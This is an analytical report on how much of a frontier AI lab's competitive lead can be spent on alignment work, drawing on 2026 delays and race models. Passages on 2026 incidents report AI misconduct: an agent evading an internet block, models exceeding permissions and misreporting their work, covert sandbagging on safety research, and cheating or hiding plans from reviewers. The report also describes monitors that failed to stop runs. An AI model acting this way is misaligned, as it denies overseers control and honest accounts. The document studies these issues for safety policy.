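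Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. By its count, the median model to reach the top of the index has stayed there for about seven weeks. This figure measures how long a model stays first, which can differ from how far ahead its developer is. If two equally good companies take turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks, each model holds first place for seven weeks although neither company has a real lead. A company that is far ahead can also lose first place by keeping its best model private.

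Epoch's comparison of open and closed models comes closer to measuring a lead. Anyone can download an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers. In May 2026, Epoch put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may since have narrowed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and that it came within 0.6 points on one index of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for only two months. But this is a single result, and a close score doesn't prove that Kimi can do the same long tasks as Astra.

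These comparisons cover only released models. Freedom Bunker also reports that people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had released. If so, both companies are further ahead of the open models than public scores suggest, but outsiders can't tell which of the two leads.

### Converting an overhead into months

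Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Let *g* be the factor by which it grows each year, and *T* the overhead of an alignment method. A project that pays the overhead needs *T* times as much effective compute as its rival for the same result, so it has to wait until growth supplies the extra factor. After *t* years, effective compute has grown by a factor of *g*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *T* gives

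t = ln T / ln g.

Suppose that each year developers use five times as much computation and better algorithms triple what they get from it. Then *g* is 15, a 2x overhead delays a project by 3.1 months, and a 10x overhead delays it by 10.2 months. If *g* were 30, the delays would be 2.4 and 8.1 months, because each doubling would take less time.

By the same formula, a lead of *L* years can absorb an overhead of at most *g*^*L*. In the table, "a few months" means three months.

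| Lead | Overhead it pays for if *g* = 15 | Overhead it pays for if *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (between American companies) | 2.0x | 2.3x |
| 4 months (closed models over open ones) | 2.5x | 3.1x |
| 6 months (over Chinese models, low estimate) | 3.9x | 5.5x |
| 12 months (over Chinese models, high estimate) | 15x | 30x |

A company that uses its whole lead on a more robust method finishes level with its rival. If the method then uncovers a problem, the company has no time left to fix it.

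Most overheads that researchers have measured on current models are well within these limits. An extra 1% of computation causes a delay of a little over a day, although the full debate format, at 2.33x, would cause a delay of almost four months. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure from a company's own operations. If that 20% applied to all of OpenAI's computation, the delay would be about 25 days, but the monitoring doesn't cover everything, so the true delay is shorter.

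A developer can also move computation from capability research to safety research. By the same formula, moving 5% to 10% would set the developer back one to two weeks, and moving 20% would set it back a month. OpenAI promised 20% to its superintelligence alignment team, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. Leike, who headed the team, wrote after resigning that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

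### An overhead that keeps rising

A constant overhead shortens the careful project's lead only once. After that, it improves as fast as its rival and stays the same number of months behind where it would otherwise be. Years later, a company that started six months ahead and took on a 2x overhead still leads by 2.9 months.

The overhead might instead rise because each generation of models needs more checking than the one before. If it is 2x in the first year, 4x in the second and 8x in the third, the total delay grows from 3.1 months to 6.1 and then 9.2. The company with a six-month lead is still ahead in the first year, falls a few days behind in the second, and is more than three months behind in the third. Its effective compute grows 15-fold each year like its rival's, but its overhead doubles each year, so the compute left after overhead grows only 7.5-fold.

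To keep its place, the company would have to make its methods twice as efficient every year. That may be possible. Anthropic cut the computation its jailbreak classifiers use by much more than half in about a year, though that is a narrow problem.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both projects' effective compute grows at the same steady rate, and that the overhead applies to all of a project's computation. The last assumption often makes the formula overestimate how much lead a method uses up. If a method multiplies only a share *a* of the computation by *T*, the total rises to 1 + *a*(*T* − 1) times the original. A tenfold overhead on a tenth of the work raises the total to 1.9x, which uses up 2.8 months of lead instead of 10.2.

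Other omissions make a method's competitive disadvantage look too small. Human review and any other work that more chips can't speed up add their full length to the delay. A method with 2x overhead and six weeks of review delays a company by about four and a half months. A company that loses customers may also have less money for chips. If its computation then grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, it would fall behind by about another month every year. If a method removes a useful ability altogether, waiting won't restore it.

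The pace of AI research also matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR's researchers thought AI itself caused much of the increase. Others can't easily check the estimate because, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

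If every developer speeds up by the same amount, leads get shorter. Suppose a company has 3.9 times its rival's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (*g* = 15), the rival needs six months to catch up. If progress becomes twice as fast, so that *g* is 225, the rival needs only three. The company's lead still covers a compute overhead of 3.9x, because each doubling also takes half as long. But six weeks of human review now uses almost half of the lead, up from about a quarter. Faster progress is therefore a much bigger problem for methods that depend on people than for methods that depend on chips.

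### What Anthropic and OpenAI delayed in 2026

Both companies held back models or training several times during the year.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Mythos, its most capable model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
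| From late September | OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | It later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

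These delays can't be added into one total of lost months. A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for its own research, whereas postponing pretraining also postpones every later model that builds on the result. Some of the delays also overlapped, so they may have barely changed the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI while helping other developers.

Amodei wrote in October that the first delay, holding back Mythos, had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts.

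OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer after incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

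OpenAI used the time to make some real improvements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a new OpenAI monitor that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting trouble, and pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again. After the August pause, it evidently still had no quick way to stop a run, or at least none that covered this case.

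OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra show the conflict between robustness and competitiveness within one product. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Customers want an agent that finishes hard tasks, but the persistence that helps it finish them may also make it exceed its instructions. OpenAI later released a successor, which Mowshowitz covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

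OpenAI has since made some of these delays permanent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use and another before release. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. A recurring review can delay a company far more than a single pause. If a company builds six generations of models a year and a two-week review holds up each one, it loses 12 weeks a year.

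Anthropic's postponed pretraining is the clearest case of a developer delaying its work before anything had gone wrong. The company wants to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and it sets Anthropic back as much as an overhead of about 1.4x on all its computation would. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out adds a little more delay with each new frontier model.

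Neither figure includes the work a company gives up when it moves staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. About 150 product engineers had begun moving to security work in April. Many of these people would otherwise have been making models more capable or easier to sell.

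### What the delays did to competition

Nobody has yet shown that any of these delays caused a company to lose its place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so its customers have seen little sign of a slowdown. The postponed pretraining won't matter until the resulting model would have gone on sale, probably in 2027.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors didn't seem worried. But Tech Trenches points out that some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day. A share price also reflects expected profits, which can rise even if a company's technical lead shrinks.

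Amodei called the delays "costly", Scripps News reports, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It also disclosed the postponed pretraining in the prospectus, a month before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't confirm how much time Anthropic gave up. But Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

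Google has kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. This isn't evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses helped Google, which might have released the same models on the same dates anyway. But a company with a three-month lead can't repeatedly spend six weeks on safety without a rival passing it, unless the rival also slows down.

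### Using AI to fit more alignment work into a lead

A lead of a few months would be worth more if AI systems could do years of alignment research in that time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can do one part of that research, fixing known faults. The study came mostly from Anthropic and used its model Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. The task was to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user).

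Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result on a forum where the other copies could build on it. The copies never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one.

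For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model told the truth in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The copies tried to raise the geometric mean of that share across three to five tests. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that closed 80% on one and nothing on the other would score zero. This scoring stopped the copies from improving results on one test while ignoring the rest.

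The best methods beat the original model on all ten faults, including on a test that the copies didn't know about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But much of a fault can remain. When Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy to see which parts of their system mattered, the full system closed only 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another.

The study also roughly compares the AI with people. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. For all seven, the AI found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. Starting the AI from a human idea made no clear difference. Running one copy cost about $4 an hour, so five copies working for 48 hours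 cost about $960, not counting the chips for training.

In a smaller experiment, the AI worked on a model slightly more capable than itself, as it would have to if each generation aligned the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Almost 17 searches of that length could run one after another during a six-week delay.

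More searches may not produce much more safety. The method works because half an hour of training and a quick test are enough to tell whether an idea is good. A three-month lead allows about 4,400 half-hour training runs in sequence on a single chip. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for two weeks, the same lead allows six tests in sequence. Running many tests at once would help, but the researchers could still learn from the results and try again only five times. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

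The check on lost ability was fairly lenient too. The team rejected a method only if it clearly worsened results on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. A small loss could pass, and so could a large loss in an untested ability, so the study can't show how high the alignment tax of these methods is.

Rivals can use AI as well, and this reduces what a lead is worth. Let *L* be the lead at the old pace of research, *a* the factor by which AI speeds up the leader's alignment work, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up the rival's capability work. The rival catches up after *L*/*s*, so the leader can do alignment work worth

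L × a/s

at the old pace. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, a six-month lead still contains only six months' worth of alignment work. If alignment work becomes four times as fast and capability work ten times, it contains 2.4 months' worth. The leader comes out ahead if its private AI is much better than the rival's, which is a good reason not to release that AI or let anyone steal it.

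There is already some evidence that AI can be worse at safety research than at similar capability research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* relays OpenAI's finding that Astra met about 10% of the requirements in coding tasks when they were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability research.

### Checking what the AI has done

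Alignment work done by AI is useful only if the developer can tell whether it is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything.

The argument starts from a difference between capability research and alignment research. A capability researcher can run a benchmark to see whether a model has improved. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible once it has the opportunity, but can't safely give it that opportunity. The researcher has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. People are often bad at such judgements. In most sciences, later experiments expose the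 errors, but a developer that has released a misaligned superintelligence may not get to run another experiment.

AI may make these errors harder to catch. Developers train it to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. It also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models also don't always report failure. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time.

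Sound experiments can also mislead if they share a weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs five experiments that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes half the time, and the model passes all five. If the experiments are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to 0.8%. If all five rest on the same questionable assumption and so amount to one experiment, the chance is still 11%. Experiments designed by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and a developer in a hurry may not notice.

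Careful human checking would use up much of a short lead. Chen and colleagues' system produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper explaining it. One person reading a paper an hour would need 40 working weeks to read them all, and ten people would need four. The team didn't have to read them all because it could use tests to pick out the best methods. On a problem without a reliable test, somebody would have to judge the work itself.

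Chen and colleagues used other copies of the AI to watch for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from a confirmed case. But the flagged cases were reviewed by Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, so the 2.4% would leave out any kind of cheating that Claude doesn't recognize.

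## Whether a leading project would spend its lead on safety

A lead of a few months can give a company time to use a slower, more robust method, but the company may prefer to keep its lead. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models of races, in which each developer does what serves it best given what the others do. They have also had people and language models play a simple race for points. In some of the mathematical models the leader slows down, and how much it slows depends on how close its rival is and what it expects the rival to do next.

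### How much safety a margin buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, which is a very simple alignment tax.

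A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the follower has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4. The follower could choose 0.19, score 0.41 and win. A 19% chance of success is poor, but the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would accept those odds. To win, the leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Its score is then 0.6, which the follower can match only by taking no precautions.

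If enmity is only 0.5, the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To beat it, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower doesn't try. In general, a leader with a margin Δ over the next team chooses

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The leader spends its whole margin on safety because keeping part of it would gain nothing. It never spends more, because it would lose.

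Safety methods that lower a project's score less also help a leader in this model. If full safety lowered the score by half a unit instead of one, the first leader could use its margin of 0.3 to reach a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

### Why knowing the rivals' positions can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

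| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they don't know their positions in the race. A team that learns it is barely ahead has to drop nearly all its precautions, while one that doesn't know its position keeps a moderate level of them. In the first column, the two teams are within 0.1 of each other in 19% of races. If they know they are this close, the winner has a more than 90% chance of causing a disaster.

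Letting teams know only their own capability is sometimes more dangerous than full openness, because weak teams then take risks and both teams in a race may be weak. The last column shows this for an enmity of 0.5.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

The leader in these examples knows that the first team to finish wins everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a contest in which arriving first only improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

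Each company in Gan's model decides how much of its computation to put into capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes later models less dangerous, and a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. Gan then asked how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. He measured danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. For a racing company, the required reduction is

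Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan used three companies, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, so the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%. A racing company therefore refuses a month's delay unless it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three companies, they would together accept the delay for 0.25 points.

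Part of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The rest comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival, which disappears when all the companies move together.

| Who slows down | Share of computation in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company of three | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 57% |
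| All three under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Restraint by one company helps, partly because its rivals also slow down a little, but it achieves only 27% as much as the common rule.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing companies would spend the 50% he had assumed. The prize's large role therefore results partly from his assumptions. When he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing company accepted a month's delay for 1.7 points, and the prize's average share of the extra risk from racing fell from 65% to 44%. The companies in his model also start even and never change their research share,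 so none can build up a lead and spend it at the end, as Greenblatt's Plan C recommends.

### Whether cheaper computation buys safety or speed

A government might try to help a careful company by subsidising its computation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) tested this in a model where competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a competitor often made the outcome safer if it was much more safety-conscious or productive than the others, but could often do harm if it was only somewhat better.

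The precipice model suggests that a government could make the race more dangerous by helping a careful team to catch up but not to get well ahead. Suppose the careful team has a capability of 0.6, the leader has 0.9, and enmity is 1. A subsidy that raises the careful team's capability to 0.8 cuts the leader's margin to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. A subsidy that raises it to 1.5 puts the careful team 0.6 ahead and lowers the chance to 40%.

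Cheaper computation for everyone has a different effect, which depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are few firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

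Better safety research can lead companies to develop AI faster. Gan found that if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But racing companies would respond by putting 61% of their computation into capability research, so the chance would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

Most of the models imply that fewer competitors would be safer. In the precipice model with full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% when *e* and µ are both 1, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four.

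Polborn, one of that paper's co-authors, had earlier reached the opposite result with a different model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). In that model, the great danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make the race less reckless. The case for merging companies is therefore weaker than the other three models make it look, unless the merger leaves only one company.

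### When a leader waits for its rival

In the models so far, developers choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold represents how much capability alignment research can handle, and it rises at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

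Suppose disasters occur at a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the threshold. The firms' behavior depends on how λ compares with two limits. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Rate of disaster | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| λ between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint |
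| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of keeping to the threshold. If the danger costs them less than that, either firm would rather race. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival races also falls behind.

Between the limits, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader exactly at the threshold, with a capability of 0.2 against the follower's 0.1. If the follower will slow down once it draws level, the leader does best to keep to the threshold and let it catch up. If the follower will go on racing regardless, the leader does best to race at once, which is worth 0.3448 to it, 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the follower catches up.

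In this model, a leader that holds back therefore gives up its whole lead, whereas the leader in the precipice model keeps just enough to win. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. A leader that puts off its precautions may later find that taking them is no longer in its interest, even though the danger has grown.

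Faster alignment research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms slow down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model in private before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Over a range of moderate risk levels, firms can show restraint only if this private period is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give way first.

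This seems to contradict the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing, but teams in the precipice model can respond to what they learn only by cutting precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also punish a rival that breaks its restraint. A leader may hurry if it knows that a rival is a week behind, but it may be able to stop training if it knows that the rival has stopped. An inspection system would be most useful if it could confirm that a rival has stopped training without revealing how far behind it is.

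### When the size of the catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026) makes the most pessimistic case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the first developer of AGI takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both sides equally.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −150 to each company, and any deployment has a 50% chance of causing one. A company deploying alone would expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so it would do better if nobody deployed. But if its rival will deploy anyway, the company expects −75 from staying out and 25 − 75 = −50 from deploying too with an even chance of being first, so it deploys.

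The loss of 75 is the same whether the company joins or stays out, so it doesn't affect the choice. If each company lost 1,500 in the catastrophe, joining would still be better by 25. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected value of deployment falls while the incentive to deploy stays the same. He also concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, since the winner would still take everything.

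Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found similar behaviour above their critical number of firms. Dziuda, one of the three, explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while they keep racing. They also found that a company that can credibly commit to slower, safer development should cause its rivals to slow down, which would be unlikely under Tan's reasoning.

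The size of the catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison only if the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would wait as long as the company waits, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −25, or −700 with the larger catastrophe. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his starts with the race under way.

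A secure lead also weakens Tan's conclusion. If a company is certain to finish first and can use its lead to reduce the risk from 50% to 20%, doing so raises its expected value from −25 to 50, so it has a strong reason to. Tan's argument applies best to developers that are almost level or can't tell who is ahead.

Tan's two remedies are to make a developer liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's prize. Liability would have to be twice the loss that the catastrophe would cause one player, and nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers beforehand, but a company that expects either to win or to be destroyed may ignore damages it would never have to pay. Sharing the prize looks more promising because, in the precipice model, it would lower enmity, and halving enmity doubles the safety that a given margin produces.

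### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they race in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

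Only the winner risked losing all their points for making unsafe moves. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all of the winner's moves had been unsafe, and half as large if half of them had been.

These rules reward small risks. If both players make nine safe moves, they tie with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright unless they lose everything, and the chance of that is only 10% even in the 90% group. Their expected score is about 99 points.

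In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people played unsafe. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their moves either. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. When both players had just played safe, those odds were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead.

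The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is fairly weak. It came from the unplanned analysis and was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. The effect also depended on the players' previous moves. If a player had just made an unsafe move and the opponent a safe one, the estimates suggest that a larger lead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. A lead may therefore encourage safe play in careful players but not in those who got ahead by taking risks. Winners made unsafe moves more often than losers, as one would expect when unsafe moves are faster.

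### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and added races with up to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the score or miscalculate a move's value. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or changing the required format for moves, could change their later choices even though the rules were the same.

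The models also had no common strategy. Two models that played unsafe equally often could react differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Individual models tended towards more extreme policies than people did. The study is therefore poor evidence about how companies would behave, and researchers who use language models to simulate an AI race should first check that the models can follow the simulation. The findings may matter more directly if companies start relying on AI advice about when to pause, since the advice could depend on how someone words the question.

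### Applying the results to real developers

All of these models fix the payoffs in advance. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also took into account the harm to everyone else. Real managers have other motives, including concern for their families and the wish to be the person who built AGI. The experiment differs from a real race in a more basic way, because only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could also harm developers that stayed behind.

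The models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger, but real developers disagree. In the example with limits of 0.5 and 1, a firm that puts the rate of disaster at 0.3 wants to race, while one that puts it at 1.2 would slow down even if its rival raced. The less worried firm is likely to set the pace. Similarly, in Polborn's model of players who value the prize differently, only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. A careful leader's estimate of the risk may therefore matter less than its closest rival's.

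Real companies will probably spend less of a lead on safety than the formula in the precipice model suggests, because they have to guess how far ahead they are, while the teams in the model know exactly.

The direction of several effects is more believable than their size. In most of these models, a leader with a close rival has little room for safety, for reasons that don't depend on exact payoffs. The leader's restraint is also more valuable when the rival also holds back, which fits the lead condition in Anthropic's policy.

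Actual delays are hard to use as a test because a company might also wait for commercial reasons. Anthropic's six-week postponement looks like a leader spending part of its lead on safety, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that is waiting for a rival to make the first mistake from one that is giving up its lead for safety.
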